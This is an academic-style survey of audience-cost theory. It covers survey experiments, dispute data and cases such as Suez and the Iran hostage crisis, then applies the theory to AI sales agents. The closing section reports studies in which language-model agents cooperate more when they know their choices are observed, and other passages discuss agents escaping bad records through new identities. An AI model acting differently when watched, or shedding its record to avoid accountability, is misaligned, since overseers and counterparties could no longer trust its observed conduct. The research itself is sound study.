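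Even an accurate forecast of the loss in approval would not be enough to predict what a leader will do. The president in the second experiment would gain 16 points by fighting a losing war instead of backing down, but a president who cared about the 4,000 soldiers might well back down and accept the lower rating. Leaders who are not seeking re-election may also care less about approval.

Leaders' decisions depend more on how they expect voters to react than on how voters would actually react, and those expectations can be studied separately. A prime minister who wrongly believes that voters will punish an empty threat has as much reason to avoid one as a prime minister who is right. In 2006, Tomz and three students presented nearly the same scenario to British members of parliament. Of the 27 who read about an empty threat, 59% thought that most voters would disapprove of the prime minister's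 conduct, compared with 15% of the 20 who read that the prime minister had stayed out.

The 44-point gap is large, although with so few MPs the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 66. The gap also can't be compared directly with the 16 points in the US survey, because the MPs were predicting what a majority would think. All 646 members were invited, but only 75 agreed to an interview, and they included a larger share of men and of people interested in foreign affairs than the House as a whole. Tomz argues that the interest in foreign affairs may be an advantage, since such members probably have the most influence on foreign policy.

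The MPs were less sure that democratic leaders are more likely than dictators to be punished for backing down. Asked who would be more likely to lose power after backing down in a military confrontation, 46% said the leader of a democracy, 32% said a dictator, and 22% saw no difference. The difference between 46% and 32% is not statistically significant. Some MPs pointed out that a dictator has nobody to share the blame with and depends on looking strong. Several also thought a dictator has more to fear from losing power, because a defeated prime minister can retire to the countryside while an overthrown dictator is often killed.

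## Whether opponents give way to public threats

Fearon assumed that democratic leaders have stronger domestic audiences than dictators, though the British MPs in Tomz's survey were unsure of this. If he was right and opponents know it, opponents should resist a democracy's threats less often than a dictatorship's. Researchers can look for this pattern in the record of past disputes without finding a leader whom voters punished, so looking for it became the standard statistical test of the theory.

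### Democracies in the dispute records

Early results favoured Fearon. Gartzke and Lupu's *Still Looking for Audience Costs* lists 1990s studies that found that democratic leaders were less likely to back down and that two democracies in a crisis took fewer steps against each other. Christopher Gelpi and Michael Griesdorf's *Winners or Losers?* (2001) found that signals of resolve made a challenger more likely to prevail in a crisis between democracies. Kenneth Schultz's *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* (2001) found that states were less likely to resist a democratic challenger.

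Schultz used the Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset, which is meant to include every case since 1816 in which one state used force against another or explicitly threatened to. He counted a target as resisting if it responded with military action of its own. He reasoned that a target that believes a threat will hesitate to escalate, so a state whose threats are believable should meet less resistance on average.

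But Schultz attributed the result to opposition parties, which want to win office and so have a reason to attack a threat that looks likely to end badly. If the opposition supports the government instead, the target can infer that the country is united and the threat is real. Democracies' threats would then be more credible than dictatorships' even if voters didn't mind leaders breaking their word. The rate of resistance alone cannot show which explanation is right.

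### Autocrats whose colleagues can remove them

Weeks in effect tested the two explanations against each other by dividing autocracies according to whether insiders could punish the leader. In the Soviet Union, Nikita Khrushchev did not control the KGB, the secret police. The officials who removed him in 1964 secured its support first, so they could plan without his finding out, and nearly all of them kept their posts afterwards. Kim Il Sung of North Korea once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo and gave high positions to relatives. Newspapers at the time reported on both leaders' standing, so foreign governments could tell that Khrushchev had reason to fear his colleagues and Kim did not.

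Her sample contained 1,582 disputes after 1945. The table gives her estimates of how often the target would respond with military action in a dispute over policy, after controlling for factors such as military power, distance and alliances.

| Type of government making the challenge | Estimated chance of a military response |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy | About 27% |
| Single-party regime | About 27% |
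| Monarchy in which the ruling family can replace the monarch | About 27% |
| Military regime | About 37% |
| New democracy | About 44% |
| Personalist regime, in which one leader controls security and appointments | About 48% |

Democracies met less resistance than autocracies as a group, as Schultz had found. But the difference came largely from personalist regimes and unstable autocracies, which met significantly more resistance. Single-party regimes did as well as stable democracies. New democracies did badly, perhaps because foreigners could not yet tell whether their elections and parliaments would hold a leader to account.

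This does not fit Schultz's explanation well, because single-party regimes usually ban open opposition. It fits audience costs better, and it suggests that the audience can be a few dozen officials who can remove the leader. Scores on a standard scale of democracy did not explain the differences between autocracies.

The types of government may also differ in other ways. Personalist leaders often weaken their armies to prevent coups, which might embolden their opponents. Weeks thinks this is unlikely to explain her result, because relative military power did not predict resistance when she left out personalist regimes. The result also held when she controlled for economic development and the target's own type of government, and when she left out countries with many disputes, such as Iraq and Israel. But Gartzke and Lupu point out that countries don't become democracies at random, and whatever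 made them democratic may also help them in crises. Whatever lets a party or a royal family keep its leader in check could also help in crises.

### Disputes without threats

A more basic problem is that many of the disputes involved no threat. A dispute can enter the dataset because one state used force, without any public commitment that its leader could break. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser found that such cases made up a large share of the data in the best-known statistical studies. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), they used a dataset of explicit threats instead and found that democracies' threats were no more likely to succeed than those of other states.

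Military action is also a loose measure of resistance. A target that takes none may have given in, or it may have ignored the threat. Suppose 100 sellers each announce a price floor of 80, and only 27 of the buyers answer with an announcement of their own. The other 73 might pay 80, or they might keep offering 70. A researcher who recorded only the announcements would count all 73 as having believed the seller.

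These problems affect the evidence for autocratic audience costs as much as the evidence for a democratic advantage, since both come from the same records. However, Downes and Sechser's findings do not refute audience costs in general. Democracies and autocracies might succeed equally often because many autocrats can also commit themselves in front of an audience. Gartzke and Lupu point out that the democratic advantage depends on Fearon's extra assumption about who has the stronger audience, and that audience costs could be real even if that assumption is wrong.

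Some researchers have therefore looked for differences among democracies. Baum and Potter (2013), in *Looking for Audience Costs in all the Wrong Places*, argue that a leader can gain credibility from an audience only if citizens can learn about foreign policy failures, and that their ability to do so depends partly on how many major parties the electoral system produces. Slantchev (2006) had argued that audience costs are higher in democracies only where the law strongly protects press freedom. Averaging over all democracies could hide an effect that exists only in those with well-informed voters.

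The state of the economy might matter too, since voters also judge leaders on it. Suzuki (2018), in *Audience costs, domestic economy and coercive diplomacy*, reasons that leaders who are subject to audience costs should be even less able to withstand a failure abroad when the economy is doing badly. An opponent who understands this should take threats made during a downturn more seriously.

### Why the sceptics expect audience costs to be rare

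Statistics of this kind can show at most that some states' threats work better than others'. To find out why opponents gave way, several scholars studied individual crises. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises after 1945 and found hardly any. They give four reasons why breaking one's word, taken by itself, matters little to the public compared with its other concerns, though they do not claim that leaders can ignore the public.

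Leaders seldom want to bind themselves to a threat. A leader in a crisis is still finding out how far the other side will go, and a binding threat made too early could lead to a war that neither side wanted. In an older study of twentieth-century crises, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no threat that created a commitment the leader did not already have. Leaders mostly warned of unspecified "grave consequences". Those who issued clear ultimatums had almost always decided to fight already, and some were looking for an excuse to attack. A vague warning lets the leader say later that the threat did not cover what the opponent did, or that a boycott was enough to carry it out.

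The public cares more about the policy than about whether the leader is consistent. Citizens who never wanted a war will be relieved when the leader backs away from one. They may criticise the leader for having made the threat, but that gives the leader no reason to carry it out.

Citizens also care about national honour whether or not their leader has threatened anyone. Schelling observed that a person who is publicly invited to play Chicken and declines has already played. A president who does nothing while a rival seizes an embassy will look weak even if he never made a threat. An audience cost is only the additional damage from having made one.

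Finally, the target may not think about the other leader's audience. Psychologists have found that people tend to see their opponents as more united than they are, and to attribute their opponents' actions to character rather than to the pressures on them. A dictator who thinks this way might see a democratic leader as bold or timid without considering what voters would do to a leader who backed down.

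The best evidence against the sceptics would be a case in which the public opposed using force, the leader threatened it anyway, and the public then punished the leader for not following through. Snyder and Borghard found no clear case of this. They then examined the crises that looked most favourable to the theory.

### Suez, 1956

The clearest ultimatum among their cases came from Britain and France. In July 1956, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal, which a British and French company had been running. The French government secretly invited Israel to invade Egypt, to give France and Britain a pretext to seize the canal. Israel attacked on 29 October. Britain and France then gave both sides 12 hours to withdraw ten miles from the canal, and demanded that Egypt let their troops occupy positions along it. They threatened to intervene in "whatever strength may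 be necessary to secure compliance" if Egypt refused.

Nasser refused, and British and French aircraft bombed Egyptian airfields. After several days, the two countries had landed only a small force at the northern end of the canal. The United States threatened to deny Britain dollars and credit while the pound was weak, and on 6 November the British and French stopped and began to withdraw, leaving Nasser in control of the canal.

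The prime minister, Anthony Eden, had therefore failed to enforce a very public ultimatum. British polls show how the public reacted.

| When Gallup asked | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ultimatum | Should Britain threaten to send in troops unless Egypt agrees to its proposals? | 34% | 49% |
| 1–2 November | Was Britain right to take military action? | 37% | 44% |
| December | Was Britain right to have taken military action? | 49% | 36% |
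| December | Was it right to accept the ceasefire? | 53% | 34% |

In August, 59% approved of the government's handling of the canal problem. Just after the ceasefire, 53% agreed with how Eden had handled the situation. Eden resigned in January because of ill health, though some hawks in his own party may also have encouraged him to go. The Conservatives increased their majority at the next election. In France, satisfaction with the prime minister, Guy Mollet, rose from 29% in July to 39% the following March.

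The Labour opposition attacked Eden for using force, and others for lying to Parliament about the arrangement with Israel. Fifteen Conservatives abstained in a vote of confidence because they wanted a tougher policy, but they had wanted one since the crisis began. Snyder and Borghard found little sign that anyone objected to the gap between Eden's threats and his actions.

Nasser seems to have paid attention to the British public, but with the opposite effect from the one Fearon's theory predicts. According to his adviser Mohammed Heikal, Nasser had planned to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war but dropped the plan after seeing film of a huge antiwar rally in Trafalgar Square. Eden's dependence on the public made his threat less frightening. This supports Schultz's theory that a divided country cannot threaten convincingly.

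Steady approval does not prove that the audience cost was zero, because the right comparison is with what Eden's approval would have been if he had never issued the ultimatum. Suppose the broken ultimatum lowered his approval by 10 points while relief at the ceasefire raised it by 10. The polls would show no change despite an audience cost of 10 points. But a leader who knew both figures would have gained nothing by fighting on, so the cost would have been too small to bind him. The seller is in the same position when the penalty for accepting 70 is less than the 10 it would gain by accepting.

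Suez is weaker evidence about whether a leader can use an audience to persuade an opponent. Eden and Mollet had already decided to attack and issued the ultimatum as a pretext, not to make a doubtful threat believable by staking their careers on it. They also partly carried out the threat, although Tomz's survey results suggest that this should have increased the cost of giving up. American pressure also gave them an excuse that voters may have accepted.

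### When the public already wanted a hard line

In other crises the public did punish a leader who looked weak. After Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, most Americans at first approved of President Jimmy Carter's patience, and 70% opposed bombing Iran's main oil terminal if Iran put the hostages on trial. By January, 58% thought he should have taken stronger action. Carter first publicly named military action as the next step on 17 April 1980, a week after a poll in which 51% said his latest sanctions were not tough enough. A rescue mission failed later that month, and he took no further military action. In June, 74% rated his handling of the crisis negatively, and in November he lost the election to Ronald Reagan.

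Carter threatened Iran, failed to follow through and lost office, which looks like an audience cost. Snyder and Borghard argue that the public wanted a tougher policy before he made the threat and would have turned against him anyway. They read the American newspaper coverage and found no direct complaints that his actions didn't match his threats. But pollsters never asked about this, so some people may have minded without anyone recording it.

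Iran's response also apparently depended more on what Carter demanded than on how publicly he demanded it. His earlier warnings of consequences if Iran harmed the hostages or put them on trial seem to have worked, and some of those warnings were private. His threats failed to get the hostages released.

India's border dispute with China is a weaker example of a leader tying his own hands than it first appears. In September 1959, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru began publishing his diplomatic correspondence with Beijing, which angered the Indian public. He reportedly told a colleague that he would lose his job if he agreed to swap territory. Some historians conclude that this anger kept him from compromising until China attacked in October 1962. But Nehru had wanted a hard line from the start. According to the historian Neville Maxwell, public interest had died down by the end of 1960, when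 Nehru chose to push troops forward into the disputed area. Indians opposed concessions because they saw China as an aggressor and expected to win. If Nehru was trying to make China give way by committing himself, it did not work.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), after studying about a dozen crises between great powers. One was the Cuban missile crisis. Fearon had used John F. Kennedy's televised announcement of a blockade of Cuba as an example of a leader creating audience costs. But *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) cites Trachtenberg's evidence that Khrushchev gave little thought to American domestic politics.

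Some threats succeeded even though the public would have preferred the leader not to carry them out. In 1994, Bill Clinton threatened to invade Haiti, and its rulers gave way although only 31% of Americans supported intervention. An audience cost can hardly explain this, because Clinton risked more disapproval by invading than by backing down. The size of the American military is a simpler explanation.

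In several of these histories, the public already wanted a hard line when the leader made the threat, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the public was enforcing the threat or its own preference. Suppose a seller's audience would impose a penalty of 20 for any sale below 80, whether or not the seller had announced that price. The buyer would have to pay 80 because of the audience, and the announcement would add only information about what the audience wanted. An audience like this can strengthen a negotiator who happens to agree with it, but it does not let the negotiator choose a commitment and make it binding.

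Chubb (2026) raises the same question about an authoritarian state in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, a case study of China's seizure of Scarborough Shoal in the South China Sea in 2012. He concludes that a wave of online nationalism helped to deter the Philippines from resisting. He argues that visible public anger draws foreign attention to a threat, while the state's efforts to manage that anger reassure foreigners that the state will not act if they comply. Chinese public anger at the Philippines did influence the Philippines in this case, but that is a separate matter from whether the public would have punished Chinese leaders for breaking their word.

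### What the archives can miss

Defenders of the theory reply that historians should rarely find audience costs because of the selection effect described in the previous section, a point Schultz had made in 2001. Snyder and Borghard answer that, under the theory, audience costs can have no effect unless leaders risk punishment.

This answer is hasty because an audience cost can change what challengers do even if no defender ever incurs it. In the deterrence model in the second section, the cost worked best when it was large enough that no defender did. A stronger part of the answer is that some leaders do fail to carry out their threats, and anyone can look at what happened to them. But that evidence is limited too, because the leaders who take the chance may be the ones with the most forgiving voters.

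Gartzke and Lupu are also unsure about audience costs, but they doubt that documents can settle the matter. The theory is about how a threat becomes credible, not just that some threats are more credible than others. Detecting that process requires knowing what leaders intended and how observers understood them, and neither is reliably documented. A prime minister who planned to create audience costs would have reason not to record the plan, because a public that learned of it might not punish the prime minister for backing down.

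A leader who makes a public threat may not have thought of it as a plan to tie their own hands. The theory only requires politicians to sense a connection between what they say, what they do and how the public reacts, not to be able to explain it. If so, the absence of any memo about tying hands is weak evidence that leaders did not commit themselves this way.

Gartzke and Lupu also object to the choice of cases. The crises in both Trachtenberg's work and the Suez study were chosen because audience costs were thought most likely to have mattered in them. If audience costs did not matter there, this shows only that they were no more important in such crises than in others, not that they rarely matter anywhere. It leaves open whether leaders can ever use them to send a believable signal.

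These objections defend the theory better when applied to the leaders who made threats than to their opponents. Eden or Kennedy might have hidden an attempt to manipulate his own voters, but Nasser and Khrushchev had no such reason to hide that they were thinking about those voters. If audience costs often persuade opponents, some opponents' records should mention them. Nasser's adviser did mention the British public, but Nasser was impressed by its opposition to the war.

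When documents are missing, researchers can infer audience costs from leaders' behaviour. Shuhei Kurizaki and Taehee Whang in 2015, and later Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, estimated the audience costs that would best explain the record of disputes. Unlike simpler statistics, this method allows for leaders who stay out of crises because they fear punishment, but the answer again depends on the model.

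The argument about what correlations can establish continues in Hoshiro (2025), *Thirty Years of the Audience Cost Theory: Correlations, Mechanisms, and Scientific Realism*.

Gartzke and Lupu would rather researchers tested the theory's assumptions, starting with whether the public knows enough about a crisis to react as the theory requires. Most people know little about foreign policy, and the media may not report a leader's commitment in a form that people remember. If the media don't, leaders will find it harder to create audience costs, and researchers who search newspapers for evidence of these costs will draw the wrong conclusions.

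### Whether people in the target country expect the punishment

Another of these assumptions is that people in the threatened country understand what the other leader has at stake. Takei and colleagues tested this directly in October 2025 with 1,404 Americans. In their scenario, set in 2035, the United States has a military base in Country B, and Country B's rival, Country A, wants it gone. The versions differ in whether Country A is a democracy or a dictatorship, and in whether its leader threatens to remove the base by force unless the Americans withdraw.

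Participants first estimated how likely Country A was to attack if the United States kept the base. They then learned that the United States had kept it and Country A had done nothing. Finally, they said whether they thought the people of Country A would approve of their leader's conduct.

| Effect of the threat | Country A is a democracy | Country A is a dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Share who thought an attack likely | 21.8 points higher | 23.7 points higher |
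| Share who thought the leader's own people would approve after no attack followed | 27.1 points lower | 30.0 points lower |

Across both kinds of government combined, the empty threat lowered expected approval by 28.6 points. This weakens the sceptics' claim that targets do not understand audience costs. Ordinary people can work out, at least when asked, that a foreign leader who makes an empty threat will be unpopular at home. The finding may not apply to a leader like Khrushchev, who had much else to think about and nobody to ask him the question.

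It is less clear that this expectation made the threat believable. The experiment compared a threat with no threat, and a threat might raise the expected chance of an attack for many reasons, including the damage that backing down would do to the leader's reputation abroad. Takei and colleagues make this point about earlier studies of public threats, including one by Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min and one by Takei alone. To isolate the audience's effect, a study would have to compare public threats with private ones. In the survey of 1,203 Americans described in the third section, public threats raised the expectation that a country would stand firm only slightly more than private threats did. Much of the 22-to-24-point increase might therefore have appeared even if the people of Country A had never heard about the threat.

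The results for dictatorships also fit poorly with the idea that the prospect of punishment makes threats credible. In the dispute records, Weeks found that challenges from personalist dictators met the most resistance, which she attributed to their colleagues' inability to remove them. But the American participants found a dictator's threat about as credible as an elected leader's. They may have thought that a dictator also needs public approval, or judged the threat without considering whether anyone could punish the leader who made it. The study measured expected disapproval, which a well-protected dictator might survive.

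Governments may also read signals differently from survey participants. Takei and colleagues note that in an earlier study of resolve, results from the American public largely held among members of Israel's parliament. But they cite Keren Yarhi-Milo's finding that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs and intuitions than on an adversary's signals. In a 2016 experiment by Quek, participants with high resolve were more willing to pay for a costly signal, but recipients did not find their threats any more credible. Quek's experiment involved sunk costs, which work differently from a public commitment.

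## Who pays when an AI agent backs down

A president who backs down can lose votes or office. An AI agent holds no office, so the loss has to fall elsewhere. It could fall on the running instance (the copy of the model handling one negotiation), the model itself, the principal, or the model's developer. The floor of 80 is credible only if the prospect of that loss influences whatever decides whether to accept 70.

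### What each of them can lose

An instance that someone started for one sale ends with the sale anyway, so shutting it down doesn't punish it the way removal from office punishes a leader. A marketplace could try milder penalties. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests restricting an agent's access to other agents, or lowering its score so that it gets fewer valuable transactions. These penalties affect only an agent that would otherwise have later transactions.

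*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, argues that AI agents respond to liability and damaged reputations even if nobody trained them to respect the law. The penalty has to hinder the agent's goals, and the agent has to learn of it while operating. An agent that aims to maximise its principal's income over a year could meet both conditions, but one whose only goal is to sell a particular phone today could not, because a later penalty can't affect that sale.

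Instructions can also make a penalty useless. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending, because its profile told it to create conflict and it treated each report against it as more conflict. Even an agent with a sales goal may not connect lost sales with its own conduct. Yang, Wang and colleagues found in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) that when lying reduced their sales, language-model merchants invented fewer product features once a note reminded them to watch their reputation and sales.

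A model that backs down can lose users, and its developer can retrain it. But a single sale would rarely prompt retraining, which would come too late to affect that sale anyway. A developer could instead train a model in advance to keep to the minimum prices it announces, and every instance of the model would have that tendency.

The developer could lose customers if its model became known for not sticking to what it announces. But the developer shapes only the model's general behavior and doesn't decide any particular sale. It may also have little reason to care if the model backs down, since buyers are its customers too and they gain when a seller's agent gives in.

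The principal is the most promising of the four because it loses money if later buyers hear about the sale at 70 and offer less, and it can instruct the agent to take that loss into account. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), it is unknown whether disapproval from other agents changes an agent's later conduct. The paper proposes a legal framework that attributes the effect of a sanction to the person or company behind the agent.

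### Replacing a leader and replacing an agent

*Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (McGillivray and Smith, 2000) models the difference between punishing a country and punishing its leader. Two countries deal with each other repeatedly. In each period, a country gets 3 if both keep an agreement, 2 if neither does, and 4 if it alone cheats.

If cheating ends cooperation permanently, a country that cheats gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later period. It should keep the agreement if the next period counts for at least half as much as the present one. If the other country instead refuses to cooperate only until the leader who cheated has gone, citizens have a reason to remove the leader, provided that doing so doesn't burden them too much. A leader who values office at 10 per period would then gain 1 by cheating and lose 10 in every later period. This leader should keep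 the agreement even if the next period counts for only a tenth as much as the present one.

In the model, citizens might punish a leader for breaking an agreement they wanted broken, because removing the leader is how they get cooperation back. McGillivray and Smith give the example of Jordan, which lost economic ties with the Gulf states because it would not enforce sanctions on Iraq. When King Hussein died in 1999, those states quickly offered money and trade to his son's government, although few of Jordan's policies seemed likely to change.

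The same arrangement would fail with an AI agent that doesn't care about keeping its job. In the model, a leader who places no value on office always gains by cheating, however much the future matters. Replacing software also costs very little. If later buyers treat the new agent as having a clean record, the principal can accept 70, switch agents and lose almost nothing. The principal therefore loses from backing down only if buyers hold it against the principal.

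### The cost in lost business

Suppose one in five later buyers looks up the seller's record, sees that it announced 80 and accepted 70, and therefore pays 10 less. The retreat then loses the seller an average of 2 on every later deal. Call this loss *L*, and let *d* be how much the next deal counts compared with the present one. *d* is less than 1 because the seller prefers money now and the next deal may never happen.

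The loss on the next deal is worth *dL* today, the loss on the one after that is worth *d*²*L*, and so on. The total is

*dL* + *d*²*L* + *d*³*L* + … = *dL*/(1 − *d*)

If *d* is 0.9, the cost is 0.9 × 2 / 0.1 = 18. Accepting 70 would earn the seller 10 and cost it 18, so it refuses and keeps to its public floor. If *d* is 0.8, the cost is 0.8 × 2 / 0.2 = 8, and the seller accepts. The seller refuses when *d* is above 5/6, or about 0.83.

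The cost must still reach 20 to secure the full price of 80. That requires a *d* of about 0.91 or a larger *L*. For example, if half of later buyers looked up the record, *L* would be 5 and the cost would reach 20 even with a *d* of 0.8.

The cost of backing down also depends on how often the seller trades. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model agents that build up a reputation and can abandon it, and note that the future counts for more when clients arrive more often. An agent that makes hundreds of sales a day might have a *d* of 0.99. A retreat that lowered its later prices by only 0.20 would then cost it 19.80. Someone selling one old phone, with nothing else to sell, has a *d* of zero, so breaking a public floor would cost them nothing in lost business.

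### Copies, new names and new models

Anything that might cut the seller's record short lowers *d*. Suppose *d* is 0.9, but the principal replaces the model every nine deals on average, and buyers disregard what the old model did. Before each deal, there is a one-in-nine chance that the retreat stops mattering, so *d* falls to 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8. The floor then no longer binds, even if the principal replaced the model only to get a better one.

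Copying an agent can weaken its commitment if the principal starts a fresh copy under a new name for each sale, because backing down in one sale then doesn't hurt later ones. Selling through ten copies under one name can strengthen the commitment, since a retreat by any of them can lower the price that all ten get. Copies that run the same model with the same instructions will probably give in at about the same point, so buyers have good reason to treat them as one seller if they can tell that the copies belong together.

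If whoever controls an agent can give it a new identity, they lose no more by backing down than it takes to start again. *Tempting the Agent* discusses ERC-8004, a proposed 2025 Ethereum blockchain standard that lets clients attach public feedback to an agent's identity. The standard does not tie that identity to a verified person or company, so whoever controls the agent may be able to abandon the identity and register another. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes AI agents as lacking the "identity friction" that makes it possible to hold people accountable.

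*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies how people in online communities can escape a bad record by changing names. In its model, players meet in random pairs, see each other's full record, and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If names are permanent, everyone can cooperate by punishing only those who have recently cheated, as long as no more than half the players leave each round. If names are free, a cheater can return as a newcomer. Established players can deter this by treating all newcomers badly at first. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium allows much more cooperation if there are many players and some occasionally make mistakes.

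Suppose a new name costs the seller 3, and buyers pay a newcomer 1 less on each of its first four sales. With a *d* of 0.9, restarting costs 3 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or about 6. The seller can therefore accept 70, change its name and be better off. The fee and the lower prices would have to total more than 10 to prevent this, and honest newcomers would have to bear them too.

| Arrangement | *d* | Loss on each later round of sales | Cost of accepting 70 |
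|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with a lasting name | 0.9 | 2 | 18 |
| A new model every nine deals on average, with a clean record | 0.8 | 2 | 8 |
| A fresh copy and a new name for each sale | 0 | None | 0 |
| Ten copies that share a name | 0.9 | 20 | 180 |
| One agent that can restart under a new name | 0.9 | 2, unless it restarts | About 6 |

Gatta and colleagues find that an established agent usually loses more if the market forces it to start again under a new name than if it keeps a damaged one, because an agent with a long record can keep much of its business after one bad report. Closing an account could therefore be a stronger penalty than lowering its score, unless the principal has other accounts. Identity registers could make names harder to abandon.

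### Reasons to expect principals to protect their record

A company's reputation can matter for longer than a politician's. Kissinger could advise Nixon to delay bad news until after an election, but a company has no final election after which its reputation stops mattering. If someone has kept the record, buyers can also look up a sale from three years ago as easily as one from last week, while voters have to remember what a president said.

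The principal can also pass the exact cost on to the agent. If a retreat would lose 18 in later business, the principal can tell the agent to subtract 18 from any offer below the announced floor. This works even if the agent doesn't care about its own future. Buyers may never see the instruction, but they can infer that a principal with a lot of later business would want to give it. A developer could make it the default, which would protect the reputation of principals who hadn't thought about it.

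### Reasons to doubt it

But the principal can give the opposite instruction. It might privately tell the agent to announce 80 and accept anything above 65, and an agent that obeys will give in even if its developer trained it to protect reputations. A principal that needs cash this week has good reason to do this, because it cares less about later deals. So does a sales manager who will have changed jobs before the lost business shows up.

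Audiences may also blame the tool. When Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017 and Lufthansa's fares rose, Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's cartel office replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tested this claim with 149 participants at a German university. Participants solved logic puzzles, then chose whether another person's payment would depend on those answers or on a substitute's. The substitute was another participant for some and an algorithm that performed equally well for others. The people affected could raise or lower the chooser's pay.

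After a failure, choosers who had relied on the algorithm received an average reward of €1.30, compared with €0.85 for those who had relied on themselves. Using a human substitute made no significant difference. The effect of the algorithm was small and only just statistically significant.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants assigned blame on a scale from 0 to 100. When a user told an AI system to make money and the system chose to hack bank accounts, participants gave the system 74 and the user 50. When the user had ordered the hacking, they gave the system 47 and the user 87. In another experiment, participants blamed the user less when the scenario included a developer that had skipped its security tests, but their judgments of the AI system hardly changed.

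None of these participants judged a broken commitment. If people react similarly to broken commitments, a principal could avoid some of the blame by letting its agent decide whether to back down.

However, the cost in lost business doesn't depend on blame. A later buyer may think the principal did nothing wrong and still offer 70, because the principal's agents have accepted 70 before. Blaming the tool lowers this cost only if buyers conclude that one agent was at fault and its replacement will be firmer. An excuse can help a president much more, because the harm to a president comes from voters' disapproval.

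### Temptations larger than the cost

An audience cost can keep a negotiator from backing down only if backing down would gain less than the cost. Suppose the seller whose retreat would cost 18 gets an unusually large item to sell. The item is worth 600 to the principal, the agent announces a floor of 800, and the buyer offers 700. Accepting would earn 100, so a cost of 18 would not stop the agent. If all the seller's later deals were also ten times as large, the cost would be 180 and the agent would refuse. Whether the cost deters the agent therefore depends on how large the present deal is compared with later business.

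McGillivray and Smith give a similar example. A country that usually gets 4 by cheating has to value the next period at least 50% as much as the present one to stay honest. If it could get 10 by cheating in one particular period, that minimum would rise to 87.5%.

A good reputation can make cheating more tempting, because clients trust the agent with more money. Suppose an agent earns a 5% fee on the money it handles, could steal half of that money, and would have to pay 20 to start again. When it handles 40, stealing earns nothing after restarting costs, while honesty earns 2. When it handles 400, stealing earns 180 and honesty earns 20. An agent that handles more money also has more future income to lose, but Gatta and colleagues identify conditions under which the temptation grows faster than that loss. Leskelä's worry that agents will honor small deals in order to break a large one is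 therefore most serious for the most trusted agents.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest consider an extreme case, a promise by the United States not to use a decisive advantage in AI to threaten other countries' survival. Such an advantage would let the United States get its way through every form of power and keep that position indefinitely. States usually punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the country that broke it, but a country with this advantage might no longer need other states. In the formula, *L* could fall almost to zero just when the temptation to break the promise was greatest.

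American voters might not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. The country's intentions could also change, either because new leaders took over or because power changed the existing ones. Patell and Guest conclude that audience costs alone are probably not enough to make such a promise credible. Some cost would remain, since the United States might prefer prosperity and a good reputation to ruling the world as a tyrant.

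Sinking costs would not solve the problem either. A state that planned to exploit its advantage would gain even more than a restrained one from preventing an attack in the meantime, so it would be willing to send the same signal. Patell and Guest see more promise in assets held in escrow that the United States would forfeit if it broke its word, though the assets would have to be worth more than it could gain by doing so.

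Even a partly credible promise could help if rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival would attack if it thought there was more than a 10% chance that the United States would use AI to destroy it. The rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival. Multiplying these gives 12.5%, so the rival would attack. If a public promise lowered the last figure to 35%, the total would fall to 8.75% and the rival would not attack.

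An agent negotiating the sale of an entire company faces a smaller version of the same problem. The owner may never sell anything as valuable again, or do any more business at all, so they would have little reputation to lose if the agent accepted less than a publicly announced minimum price.

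## How language-model agents behave when they are watched

The prospect of losing business can keep a seller's agent from going below its floor of 80 only if the agent acts differently when its conduct is recorded and other agents later treat it differently because of that record. Researchers have begun to test both conditions, mostly in cooperation games and less often in bargaining.

### Public and anonymous choices

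In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had agents play one round of the prisoner's dilemma with a stranger, and varied whether the agents were told that others would see their choice. An agent scored 3 if both cooperated, 1 if both defected, 5 if it alone defected and 0 if it alone cooperated. In half of the 1,000 trials, the prompt said that future opponents would see the choice, and that cooperating would raise the agent's public score by 1 while defecting would lower it by 1. In the other half, it said the choice was anonymous and would leave no record.

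The observability effect is the share of agents that cooperated in public minus the share that cooperated in private. Jung and colleagues report it for two families of small open models, but not for each model separately.

| | Reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Olmo-3-7B-Think) | Instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on cooperation of making the agent's own choice public | +11.6 points | +3.9 points |
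| Effect on cooperation of an opponent with a high public score instead of a low one | +53.2 points | +37.2 points |

Both model families cooperated more in public, but the opponent's record affected their choices far more than their own record did. The instruction-tuned models even cooperated more in private than in public against opponents with certain scores.

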